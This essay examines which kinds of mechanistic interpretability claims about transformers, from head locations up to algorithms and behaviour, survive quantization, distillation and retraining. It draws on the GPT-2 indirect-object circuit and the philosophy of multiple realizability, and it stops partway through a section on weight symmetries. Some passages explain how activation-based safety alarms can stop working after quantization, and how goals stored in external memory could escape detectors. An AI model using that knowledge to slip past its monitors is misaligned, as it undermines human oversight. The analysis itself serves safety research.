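# At what level of description should interpretability findings be expected to hold?

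## What an interpretability finding claims, and what can change beneath it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. Engineers design a network's architecture and training procedure, but training alone sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network computes. Researchers have to work backwards from those numbers to understand how the network works. They run it on chosen inputs, record the values that appear inside it, change some of them, and try to say what the parts are doing. A finding might be that one component in a late layer copies names, or that a certain pattern of activity represents a city.

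Every interpretability finding comes from one network with one set of weights, and that network rarely stays the same. Companies round the weights to save memory, delete those that seem to matter least, train small models to imitate large ones, and release new versions. Whether a finding still holds after such a change depends on exactly what researchers claimed. One experiment can yield both "head 9 of layer 9 copies names" and "the network answers with the name that occurs only once", and a change can make the first claim false while the second stays true.

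### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a score, the logit, to every token that might come next. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe its insides as a set of components around a shared channel. At each token position the network keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as a code for the token and its position. Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The stream after the last layer is therefore a plain sum,

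*h* = *h*₀ + *a*₁ + *m*₁ + *a*₂ + *m*₂ + …

where *h*₀ is the starting vector and each layer contributes one term *a* from its attention heads and one term *m* from its multilayer perceptron, or MLP.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head working at one token gives each earlier token a weight and copies over a weighted mixture of what the residual stream holds at those tokens. Researchers say that the head "attends" to the tokens with high weights. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the longer vector are the MLP's neurons. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI published in 2019 and which is a standard test model in this field, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 768 numbers in its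 residual stream at each position, and 3,072 neurons per MLP. Researchers count from zero and write "head 9.6" for head 6 of layer 9.

Single neurons are awkward units of analysis because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers now more often use features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, typically as a direction in its activations (its internal values on a given input). The further the activation vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that finds such directions without anyone naming them beforehand. Researchers train it to rebuild the first network's activations from a large dictionary of candidate features, using only a few at a time. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out one task.

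Researchers intervene on a model to test whether a correlation is causal. In ablation, they set a component's output to zero or to its average, which shows what depended on it. In activation patching, they copy a value from one run into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. Researchers store one component's output while the model runs on "The Eiffel Tower is in", then substitute it for that component's output when the model runs on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers Paris instead of Rome, that component matters for recalling where landmarks are.

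### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known circuit in a language model identifies indirect objects. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small does this task, which they named indirect object identification (IOI). Working back from the output, they replaced each attention head's direct contribution to the logits with its value from a sentence about three unrelated people, and looked for the heads where this most reduced the lead of "Mary" over "John". Then they looked for the heads that fed those heads, and so on. They ended with 26 heads in seven classes.

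| Class | Heads | Role on this task |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and mark the name as repeated |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the token after it |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Use that copy to mark the repetition by a second route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the mark to the end of the sentence and turn the name-movers' attention away from "John" |
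| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the name that is left and copy it to the output |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly copy names when the regular name-movers are missing |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, John. To check the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. They left the MLPs unchanged. In the intact model, Mary leads John by an average of 3.56 logits, or odds of about 35 to 1. The circuit kept 87 per cent of that lead.

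The circuit did less well on harder tests. Ablating all three name-movers reduced the lead by only 5 per cent because the backup heads compensated, so a head can be important in a normal run even if removing it changes little. If the circuit were complete, removing the same heads from it and from the full network should hurt both about equally, but a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal left the two differing by as much as 3.09 logits. Despite these gaps, the circuit is a good account, and about as good as accounts of this kind get for a language model.

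### One finding, five claims

A *location claim* ties a job to a numbered part, such as the claim that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 copy the indirect object to the output. Such claims are repeatable as long as the weights stay the same. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes a new patching experiment on the same task, in which 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 again push towards the right name and 10.7 pushes against it. The claims are also narrower than they sound, because "name-mover" describes only what a head does on the sentences in this task. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the ten strongest SAE features of each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small and estimated that about 90 per cent of the heads do more than one job. Head 10.2, a backup name-mover in the table above, also copies digits and helps to complete web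 addresses.

A *direction claim* says that a particular vector represents something. For example, the S-inhibition heads must pass the name-movers some signal about which of the two names to avoid. Makelov and colleagues found a single direction that carries this signal in the residual stream after layer 8, at the last token. The position along this direction reflects whether the indirect object or the subject came first. When they patched this direction between sentences with opposite name orders, the model switched to the wrong name in 74.8 per cent of cases. Patching the entire residual stream at the same point caused the switch in only 54.8 per cent.

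Location and direction claims are both tied closely to a particular network. Renumbering the heads within a layer makes the location claim false but doesn't change what the vector means. Rotating the coordinates of the residual stream, and adjusting the weights that read and write it to match, leaves head 9.9 copying names, but the old list of 768 numbers no longer gives a meaningful direction. Neither change has to alter the network's outputs. It seems best to put both kinds of claim together at the lowest level, with looser claims above them.

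A *wiring claim* describes what a network's parts do and how they connect, but not where they are. For example, parts that detect a repeated name feed parts that suppress attention to it, and those feed parts that copy whichever name is left. This could be true of a network with forty layers, or of one in which the copying happens in layer 3. The claim doesn't specify the content of the signals between parts. Wang and colleagues knew that the detectors sent a signal about position, and guessed that it encoded the distance between the two occurrences of the repeated name. Kissane and colleagues later found that it records whether the repeated name had come before or after the word "and". When they changed the names, the absolute positions and the spacing all at once, keeping only that relation to "and", the signal retained 93 per cent of its effect. When they changed only "and" to "alongside",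 it retained 43 per cent. Wang and colleagues' 2022 account was right about the connections but wrong in its guess about the signal's content, and the network had not changed between the two studies.

An *algorithm claim* gives the steps without specifying which parts of the network carry them out: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, output the one that remains. A short computer program or a person with a pencil could follow the same steps, but the claim still predicts where the network should go wrong. Wang and colleagues wrote passages in which Mary's name occurs twice as well as John's, so that discarding repeated names leaves none to output. GPT-2 small gave John a higher probability than Mary 23.4 per cent of the time on these passages, compared with 0.7 per cent on the ordinary sentences, where only John's name is repeated. Adding another mention of John to the ordinary sentences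 instead lowered the rate to 0.4 per cent.

The steps can be divided more or less finely. The S-inhibition heads pass on both the identity of the repeated name and its position. The same team reversed each signal separately and found that Mary's lead was roughly 2.31*P* + 0.99*T*, where *P* (position) and *T* (name) are each +1 when the signal is intact and −1 when it is reversed. Position therefore affects the lead more than twice as much as the name does, so "avoid the place where the repeated name stood" describes GPT-2 small more closely than "discard the repeated name". A network that tracked only names would fit the three-step description but not the finer one.

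A *behaviour claim* mentions only inputs and outputs. For example, GPT-2 small scored the indirect object above the subject in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 generated sentences. Measured accuracy depends on how the claim defines success. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7 per cent for the same model on the same task, probably because scoring the right name above one other name is easier than predicting it as the next word. Very many different networks can satisfy the same behaviour claim. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari trained small transformers from scratch on a symbolic version of the task, and one answered perfectly with a single layer, two heads and no MLPs, which is too small to contain a chain of seven classes of head.

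As claims move up from location and direction to behaviour, they specify less about the mechanism and are true of more possible networks. Philosophers use the term multiple realizability for cases like this, where many different arrangements could perform the same function. The more general claims leave out useful information. A reader can predict from the algorithm, but not from the 99.3 per cent figure, that a second Mary will cause trouble. Repairing the fault requires a still lower level of description, because the person making the edit has to know where in the network the algorithm is carried out.

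### Marr's three levels

The idea that one machine has several true descriptions is much older than language models. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr argued that understanding an information-processing device requires explanations at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

Marr's computational level describes what a device does and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for them in two piles comes to the same total, and returning an item cancels its price. Together these conditions define addition, regardless of how the numbers are written. The algorithmic level specifies a representation and a procedure. Most registers use decimal digits, start with the rightmost column and carry when the sum passes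 nine, though binary digits with suitable rules would work as well. The implementational level describes the physical device. A child adding on paper may follow the same steps as the transistors in a cash register. Marr also mentions a computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built out of Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, which ran the standard unbeatable method for tic-tac-toe. He thought the levels were only loosely coupled, with a wide choice at each.

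He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) apply the scheme to neural networks. They count the network's own neurons and circuits as the implementation, which is sensible for interpretability, although strictly speaking the hardware of GPT-2 small is a chip. A location claim then belongs to the implementational level, an algorithm claim to the algorithmic level and a behaviour claim to the computational level. The behaviour claim covers only half of that level, because the 99.3 per cent figure describes what the network does but not why.

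Direction and wiring claims fit Marr's levels less neatly. The claim that GPT-2 small keeps a two-valued variable for name order is about representation, which Marr placed with the algorithm, while the claim that the variable lies along a particular vector is about implementation. Wiring claims fall between the two levels. They would fit the older version of the scheme in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976), which had four levels, with "mechanisms" such as adders and memories between the algorithm and the hardware. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) likewise point out that the implementational level contains several grains of description, from neurons to circuits. They also argue that finding a component that affects a behaviour does not by itself explain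 how the behaviour comes about, a criticism that applies to many location claims.

### What happens to networks after the research

Most changes to a network, or to its place in a product, fall into five kinds, which differ in how much of the original they keep.

Of the changes that can happen beneath a finding, rewriting the model's implementation preserves the most. Engineers can reorder attention heads, merge matrices or adapt the model to a different chip, and its outputs stay the same apart from tiny differences in arithmetic, even where the stored weights look entirely different.

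Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. With 4 bits instead of 16, for instance, each weight has only 16 possible codes, so the network computes with rounded values. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) distinguishes two methods. Post-training quantization rounds the weights of a finished network, which takes little compute but can reduce accuracy. Quantization-aware training builds the rounding into training, which preserves accuracy better but requires retraining the whole network. Because retraining also shifts the weights, a finding about the original weights has to hold across a larger change.

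Pruning sets some weights to zero and may leave the rest unchanged. Whether it changes a model more than quantization does depends on how many weights it removes. Removing a few that were already close to zero changes the model less than rounding every weight to 4 bits, but removing half of the weights usually changes it at least as much.

Distillation trains a second network, the student, to imitate the outputs of the first, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and need not inherit any weights. If it has six layers, a claim about layer 9 has nothing to refer to, and only an experiment can show whether the student has its own name-movers. Training from scratch preserves the least, perhaps the architecture and the data, or perhaps only the task. Even with the same architecture and data, the new network starts from different random weights and ends with different trained ones.

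People often rely on an interpretability finding across one of these changes without checking that it still holds. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) describes the usual case. Researchers extract features from a full-precision model and use them to build safety audits or to steer the model, but the deployed copy may be quantized. Engineers judge the quantized copy by its behaviour. They accept it if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, stays near the original's, or if it does about as well on benchmarks. Suppose an auditor finds a direction in the research copy that becomes active when the model is about to give a false answer, and sets an alarm on it. If quantization has shifted that direction in the deployed copy, the alarm may stop working even though every benchmark score is unchanged.

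## The argument from multiple realizability and its critics

Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about a problem much like this auditor's. When two systems do the same thing with different parts, which claims about one also hold for the other? Their examples are humans, octopuses and imaginary Martians instead of two copies of a language model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* defines the disputed thesis as the claim that one psychological kind, such as pain, can have many distinct physical kinds as its realizers. A realizer is the lower-level arrangement that has the property or performs the function. For pain, it might be a brain state in a mammal and an electronic state in a suitably programmed computer.

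If multiple realizability is true, psychologists may be able to state laws that hold for any creature with a mind, whatever its brain is like. By the same reasoning, a claim about which algorithm a network runs could also be true of a copy with rounded weights and of a distilled student, even if their weights differ from the original's. Whether this reasoning works depends largely on when two realizers of the same state or algorithm count as different, which is the subject of much of the later debate.

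### Putnam's octopus and Fodor's money

The thesis began as an objection to the mind–brain identity theory of the 1950s, which held that mental states match brain states one to one, as water matches H₂O (Polger, 2024, *Multiple Realizability*). In *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), Putnam argued that defenders of the theory would have to find a physical-chemical state that any creature is in exactly when it is in pain. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses must all be capable of that state, and no creature that cannot feel pain may be capable of it. The theory requires such a state for every psychological predicate, so it is false if even one, such as "hungry", applies to both mammals and octopuses but goes with different brain states in each. Putnam thought it very unlikely that evolution had arrived at the same brain state many times over, though he admitted it was possible, since evolution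 produced nearly the same eye in octopuses and mammals from different kinds of cell.

Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state. He modelled an organism as a machine with a table that gives the probability of every next state and every output for each combination of internal state and sensory input. The table identifies a state only by its relations to inputs, outputs and other states, so creatures made of different materials can share one table. His proposal is more specific than a claim about behaviour, because the table lists internal states and the transitions between them, but it doesn't specify where in the body those states are.

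Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to every science above physics. Suppose a higher-level science has a law that situations of kind *S*₁ bring about situations of kind *S*₂. Reducing this law to physics, in the sense Fodor attacked, takes three further laws:

*S*₁*x* ⇄ *P*₁*x*,  *S*₂*x* ⇄ *P*₂*x*,  *P*₁*x* → *P*₂*x*

The first two are "bridge laws", which match each higher-level kind with a physical kind, and the last is an ordinary law of physics. Fodor's example of a higher-level law was Gresham's law, the economists' rule that bad money drives out good. He granted that every exchange of money is a physical event. But some exchanges involve strings of wampum (shell beads), some involve dollar bills, and some involve signing a cheque. A physical description that covers them all would be a long list joined by "or":

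*Sx* ⇄ *P*₁*x* or *P*₂*x* or … or *P*ₙ*x*

A bridge law would also have to list every monetary system that could exist, which nobody could do. Fodor denied that such a list picks out a physical kind, or that joining laws with "or" gives another law. For example, it is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrate, and a law that friction produces heat, but it is not a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction produces either carbohydrate or heat.

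The whole argument has three steps:

1. One mental kind has realizers of many different physical kinds.
2. Therefore nobody can restate a law about the mental kind as a law about one physical kind.
3. Therefore the higher-level science is autonomous.

Fodor's account also explains why higher-level laws have exceptions while the physics beneath them has none. For the higher-level law to hold, each realizer of *S*₁ must lead to some realizer of *S*₂ through its own physical process. If one does not, the higher-level law fails in that case, although the physical laws still hold. Algorithm claims about networks should have exceptions for the same reason. A network that almost always discards repeated names may fail to do so on a sentence where two internal values are so close that rounding reverses their order, and its weights would explain the failure.

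### Kim's jade

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, accepted that mental kinds have many realizers and used this against Fodor's conclusion. His example was jade. People once thought jade was a single mineral, but the name covers two, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in molecular structure. Suppose millions of green samples seem to confirm that jade is green, but every sample turns out to be jadeite. "Jade is green" combines a law about jadeite with a law about nephrite, and these samples support only the first.

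Kim argues that jade is not projectible, meaning that observed cases don't count as evidence about the next case. If mixed kinds were projectible, statements about them would be too easy to confirm. For example, every copper wire that conducts electricity is also an instance of "anything made of copper or wood conducts electricity". If the wires confirmed that statement, they would also confirm what follows from it, that wood conducts. A kind can still be projectible if its description contains "or". "African or non-African emeralds" is one such kind, because emeralds from anywhere are alike in the ways that matter.

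Kim then asked why pain should be any different from jade. Suppose psychologists have shown that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety in humans. They do so because of how human brains are wired. The Martians in the thought experiment are wired differently, so the human evidence gives no reason to expect the same of them. It doesn't help to call pain a functional property, the property of having some state that plays the pain role. If three states play that role, Kim argued, then having one of them is the same property as having the first, the second or the third.

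This leaves the defender of autonomous psychology with a dilemma. If the realizers are alike in the relevant respects, the mental kind corresponds to a physical kind, and reduction succeeds. If they differ in those respects, nobody should expect a generalisation to carry over from one to another. Kim expected psychology to break up into separate theories for separate types of physical structure. He noted that even one system might contain alternative mechanisms for the same function. GPT-2 small's backup name-movers are an example.

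Neural networks raise the same difficulty. Suppose researchers train fifty transformers from scratch and find in all of them that a second mention of Mary causes the fault described earlier. They want to conclude that a distilled student model has the fault too. If the student solves the task by a different route, the results from the fifty transformers don't support that conclusion, just as findings about jadeite don't support conclusions about nephrite.

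Fodor (1997), in *Special sciences*, agreed with Kim that jade is just two minerals under one name, but denied that pain is like jade. Functionalists never said that pain is the same property as the list of its realizers, so Kim could not assume that pain has the list's defects. Observation has to settle whether generalisations about pain project, and the success of the higher-level sciences suggests that many such generalisations do. Fodor admitted that he could not explain why countless different arrangements of particles produce the same large-scale regularities. He asked "why is there anything except physics?", which Loewer (2009) later used as a title.

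Fodor seems right that the matter is empirical, but his reply doesn't fully answer the challenge. Success with the realizers examined so far is a weak reason for confidence about a new one unless something explains why they all behave alike. Sometimes there is such an explanation. Coins and cheques follow the same economic rules because people accept both as payment, and this acceptance has little to do with metal or paper. Natural selection can likewise favour the same effect in animals that achieve it in different ways.

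Training gives us good reason to expect networks trained on the same task to behave similarly on inputs like the training data, because it pushes them all towards low error on that data. It doesn't directly push them towards any particular algorithm, so we should expect two networks to share one only if few algorithms achieve low error, or if the architecture and training procedure make one of those algorithms much easier to learn than the rest.

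### When two realizers really differ

Kim's dilemma does not settle how to tell real differences from superficial ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* lists disputes over how to sort things into types among the most widely discussed replies to the original argument.

In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999), an influential reply to the argument from multiple realizability, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued that philosophers had compared minds coarsely and brains finely. People say that a hungry human and a hungry octopus are in the same mental state, although the two behave quite differently, but treat any chemical difference between their brains as a difference in brain state. Neuroscientists, by contrast, identify brain areas partly by function and use the same names for areas in different species. Bechtel and Mundale concluded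 that most of the supposed multiple realization disappears when minds and brains are compared at the same level of detail.

McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, reply that this attempt to do away with multiple realization works only while all the examples are animals. To say that an artificial network shares a brain state with a human, one would have to define "prefrontal cortex" purely by what it does. Prefrontal cortex would then have realizers in both cells and silicon, so multiple realization would reappear one level down. This seems a good answer, but the warning about comparing functions and realizers at different levels of detail still applies. Someone who says that two language models "both detect repeated names, but with completely different weights" has compared their functions loosely and their weights exactly. Almost any two networks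 would count as multiple realizers by that standard.

In *Multiple Realizations* (2000), Lawrence Shapiro proposed that two things count as different realizations of a kind only if they differ in how they do the job. A steel waiter's corkscrew and an aluminium one fail this test, because both metals are rigid enough to pull the cork and no other difference between them matters. A waiter's corkscrew and a winged one are a better case, because one works by a single lever and the other by a pair of toothed arms that lift the screw. Shapiro added a dilemma close to Kim's: when realizers do differ in this way, they may have little in common beyond the function that defines them, which would leave only trivial generalizations such as "corkscrews remove corks". He doubted that multiple realization was as common as philosophers supposed. Rosenberg, in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*,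 responded to Shapiro's attempt to protect biology and psychology from the consequences of that doubt.

In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Shapiro turned the corkscrew test into four conditions. Two things are multiple realizers of a kind only if

1. the higher-level science puts them in the same kind;
2. the lower-level science puts them in different kinds;
3. the lower-level differences are among the features that make them members of the shared kind; and
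4. those differences do not merely match variation that the higher-level science already recognises within the kind.

The indirect object task shows how the conditions apply to networks. If an engineer renumbers the heads of GPT-2 small, the old and new versions differ in a way that doesn't contribute to finding the right name, so they fail the third condition. A harder case is comparing GPT-2 small, which relies on position, with a network that tracks only names. They do the job differently, but both output "Mary" on ordinary sentences. Researchers could separate them by giving them activations in which the position and the name conflict. If the higher-level description is detailed enough to include those responses, it already puts the two networks in different subkinds, and the fourth condition fails. Whether they are two realizers of one algorithm or two different algorithms depends on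 how detailed the description of the algorithm is.

Biological cases can be just as hard to classify. In one experiment, researchers redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the auditory cortex, and the animals could apparently still see. Polger reports that sceptics answer that the function was not quite the same, because the ferrets saw much worse than normal ones. They add that the realizer was not entirely different, because the auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex.

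In *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder modelled the pyloric network, a small group of nerve cells that moves part of the crustacean stomach in a repeating three-part rhythm. Their model had three cells and seven synapses (connections between cells). They made five versions of one cell, five of another and six of the third, gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, and simulated all 20,250,000 combinations. About a fifth produced the three phases in the right order, and roughly 450,000, or 2 per cent of the total, also had timing within the range measured in real lobsters. These circuits differed widely in their synapse strengths and cell properties, and some with very different settings produced almost indistinguishable rhythms.

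These differences pass Shapiro's test, since synapse strengths are part of how the circuit makes its rhythm. A finding that one synapse is strong could be true of one animal and false of another with the same rhythm. But all the circuits came from one basic plan, in which a pacemaker cell inhibits the other two and they recover one after the other. A claim about that plan could hold across hundreds of thousands of circuits with few exact settings in common. The simulation can't show how common such variation is in living lobsters, and circuits that match under normal conditions might respond differently to heat or injury.

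In *Mechanistic Abstraction* (2016), Worth Boone and Gualtiero Piccinini argue that describing a mechanism well usually means leaving out details that make no difference to the phenomenon. Philosophers had often assumed that a mechanistic explanation improves with every added detail, so that anything abstract must describe a function rather than a mechanism. But "a pacemaker inhibits two followers" is abstract and still describes parts and what they do to each other. Wiring claims about neural networks are likewise claims about mechanism, even though they give no layer numbers or weights.

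### Why multiple realizers don't make the details irrelevant

McGrath and Russin distinguish two sorts of autonomy that might follow if one kind has many realizers and no single physical law can replace the higher-level law. Ontological autonomy means that mental kinds are real kinds that cannot be identified with kinds of brain state. They think multiple realizability supports this, given some plausible further premises. Methodological autonomy means that researchers can and should study the mind without studying brains or artificial networks. They deny that this follows from multiple realizability.

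Their example is chess. People can play with plastic pieces, on a screen, or with coconuts on a beach, so being a pawn doesn't depend on shape or material. A student of strategy can ignore what the pawns are made of, but only because the student already knows the rules. Someone working out the rules by watching would benefit from noticing that the eight pieces in the front row look alike, since this suggests that they move alike. That clue might be missing on a beach, but it is still a good one on an ordinary board.

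McGrath and Russin use the distinction against two opposing positions. In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks are at best "mere" implementations of the symbolic systems psychologists already studied, and so can't tell us how the mind works. Bechtel and Mundale argued that the mind is not multiply realized, because multiple realization would make neuroscience irrelevant to psychology, and neuroscience is plainly relevant. Both arguments assume that if the mind is multiply realized, its implementation is irrelevant to psychology. McGrath and Russin point out that even if a language model turns out to implement the grammatical structures linguists describe, linguists may still learn from its internals which operations it uses and whether a learner can acquire them from data alone.

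The best reply to McGrath and Russin is that a single realizer can also mislead. An observer who notices that the front-row pieces look alike might also notice that every piece has felt on its base, but couldn't tell from that one board which observation is about chess. The observer would need to see a second set, or try playing without the felt, to find out. Similarly, interpretability researchers can ablate parts of a single network to learn what matters in it, but they can't learn from that network alone which of those things another network would need. McGrath and Russin leave room for this, since they claim only that lower-level details can inform higher-level theories, not that they must.

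How much a detail matters also depends on how far it is below the level being explained. *Autonomy generalised* treats it as uncontroversial that the other sciences are methodologically autonomous from fundamental physics. Psychologists can study implicit bias without a theory of quantum gravity, for example. But multiple realizability may not be the reason for this autonomy. *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond* points out that even if psychological processes were abstract computations that could run on anything, this would not explain the autonomy of geology or meteorology, whose subject matter is clearly not computation. For neural networks, the physics of transistors is usually far enough down to ignore. But the weights are only one step below the algorithm, and quantization shows that even a chip's number format can matter.

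Reductionists can also defend a weaker thesis that keeps the part that matters to an engineer. Sober, in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, separates the thesis that physics can explain every higher-level law from the thesis that it can explain every occurrence that the higher-level sciences explain. A long list of realizers makes a law awkward to restate, but it is much less of a problem for someone who wants to know why a particular network gave a particular wrong answer, because there is only one realizer to examine.

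### One true description or several

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system often takes several models that suit different purposes and don't reduce to one. For example, a biologist can treat a firing neuron as a simple part of a larger mechanism, or explain the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither description is the uniquely mechanistic one. Similarly, an algorithm, a wiring diagram and a set of weights can all be true of one network, and according to the paper it is a mistake to ask which of them is the real explanation.

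Williams and colleagues apply this to a familiar puzzle about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE may find one broad feature or several narrow ones in the same activations, depending on the experimenter's choices. Researchers often treat this splitting as a defect that hides the network's true features. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single true set. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

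They also distinguish the vehicle of a representation, such as a direction in activation space, from its content, which is what it stands for. A claim that a direction represents something is about both, and a change to the network can leave that direction no longer carrying that content. If the direction shifts and the auditor's alarm stops going off, for instance, the model may still contain the information the alarm was meant to detect.

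Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, come closer to defending a single true explanation. They hold that a trained network contains an ideal explanation of its own behaviour, stated in terms of the structure it has learned, and that other explanations are faithful to the extent that they match it. By their definition, an explanation's intermediate values for each layer must closely match the network's activations at that layer. They place faithfulness at Marr's algorithmic level.

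Their definition usefully rules out explanations that reach the right outputs by the wrong steps. But it also ties the steps to particular layers, so it combines a claim about the algorithm with a claim about its location. Suppose a 12-layer teacher and a 6-layer student both find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other. A layer-by-layer explanation of the teacher could not be faithful to the student, although the steps are the same. For deciding what carries over between models, it is better to keep the order of the steps separate from their location.

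Pluralism has its own weakness. If every description is good for some purpose, an auditor could excuse any failed finding by saying it was meant for a different purpose. A pluralist's best answer is that the answer to a question depends on the network, even though our purposes determine which question we ask. Someone may describe GPT-2 small as seven classes of head or as 144 separate heads, but either description predicts what will happen when a particular head is ablated, and an experiment can prove it wrong. This meets the objection within one network, but it doesn't establish which of the acceptable descriptions will still be true after the network changes.

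### The worry about substrates

Some AI safety researchers are more pessimistic. They argue that findings tied to one substrate may not carry over to the next, which would weaken any safety assurances that depend on them. They define a substrate broadly as the environment in which a system runs, including the architecture and the algorithm as well as the hardware. In their view, interpretability research depends on the assumptions that AI systems will keep enough of their present structure for today's methods to work, and that this structure is a reliable basis for predictions about safety. Both assumptions could fail. For instance, if developers connect a model to tools and an external memory, some of its goals might be stored outside the network, where a detector trained on the network's activations would not find them.

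One of their examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. In principle it can run any computer program. But understanding in detail how a complicated program works on the grid would help little with debugging or speeding up the same program on an ordinary computer. Moving an insight between such different substrates takes skilled work each time, and there is no general recipe for it.

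The best reply is that this depends on the insight. If the program sorts a list wrongly because it compares the wrong two entries, it will do so on both the grid and the computer, and a programmer who found the error on one would know what to look for on the other. If the program is slow because of where it stores its data, that finding does not carry over. The same researchers give a supporting example. Quicksort and mergesort, two standard sorting methods, both take a number of steps that typically grows in proportion to *n* log *n* for a list of *n* items, on any machine, but which one runs faster in practice depends on how the processor handles memory.

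Some structure also seems to survive changes of architecture. Mamba is a type of language model that updates a running summary of the text instead of attending back to earlier tokens. Ali and colleagues showed in 2024 that its computation is mathematically equivalent to a hidden form of attention. They still had to adapt tools built for transformers before they could use this equivalence.

The pessimists don't recommend falling back on theories general enough to hold for every possible substrate. Such theories omit details that often determine how a real system performs, and someone has to add those details back by hand. This is a fair criticism of relying only on claims about behaviour or very abstract algorithms, and a reason to look for findings between the two extremes.

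### What the debate predicts

Kim's challenge and Fodor's reply are compatible if projectibility depends on the particular generalisation. Suppose that pain causes anxiety in humans because a damage signal repeatedly interrupts a system that plans ahead. If Martians have a damage signal and a planning system connected in the same way, the generalisation should hold for them, whatever their brains are made of. If pain instead causes anxiety through a hormone that only humans have, the generalisation should not hold for Martians. The physical difference between humans and Martians is equally large in both cases.

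This implies that an interpretability finding should carry over to other realizers to the extent that they share the causal structure it describes. For example, "a part that detects repeated names feeds a part that suppresses attention to them" should be true of a separately trained network if it has two such parts connected in that way, but not of an equally accurate network that reaches the same answers differently.

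The rule also predicts that a finding that combines several claims, as Wang and colleagues' circuit does, can survive in part. Researchers would miss this if they reported only whether the circuit survived. They would also have to decide beforehand which parts of the two networks correspond, because with enough freedom in the matching, they could find almost any computation in almost any system.

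## Networks rewritten without changing their outputs

The parts of two networks are easiest to match when one network was made from the other by a known rule. An engineer can reorder a network's neurons, rescale them or rotate the coordinates of its residual stream, then adjust the neighbouring weights so that no output changes. The rule that produced the new weights also determines exactly how the parts of the two networks correspond.

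Write *f*(*x*; *w*) for the output of a network with weights *w* on input *x*. A rewrite *T* of the weights is a parameter-space symmetry if

*f*(*x*; *T*(*w*)) = *f*(*x*; *w*)

for every input and every setting of the weights. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) draws the consequence for anything researchers might measure: a quantity that changes under such a rewrite belongs to one particular set of weights and not to the function the network has learned. Algebra alone can therefore rule out some readings of a finding. It can't show that a finding which passes will also hold in a separately trained network.

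### Reordering and rescaling neurons

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. The neurons use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

*y* = 2·ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + 3·ReLU(*x*₂ − 1)

If *x*₁ = 5 and *x*₂ = 2, the neurons have the values 3 and 1, and the output is 2×3 + 3×1 = 9. Here are the network and two rewrites of it, all run on that input.

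| Version | Formula | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2·ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + 3·ReLU(*x*₂ − 1) | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Reordered | 3·ReLU(*x*₂ − 1) + 2·ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Rescaled | 2·ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + 0.3·ReLU(10*x*₂ − 10) | 3 | 10 | 9 |

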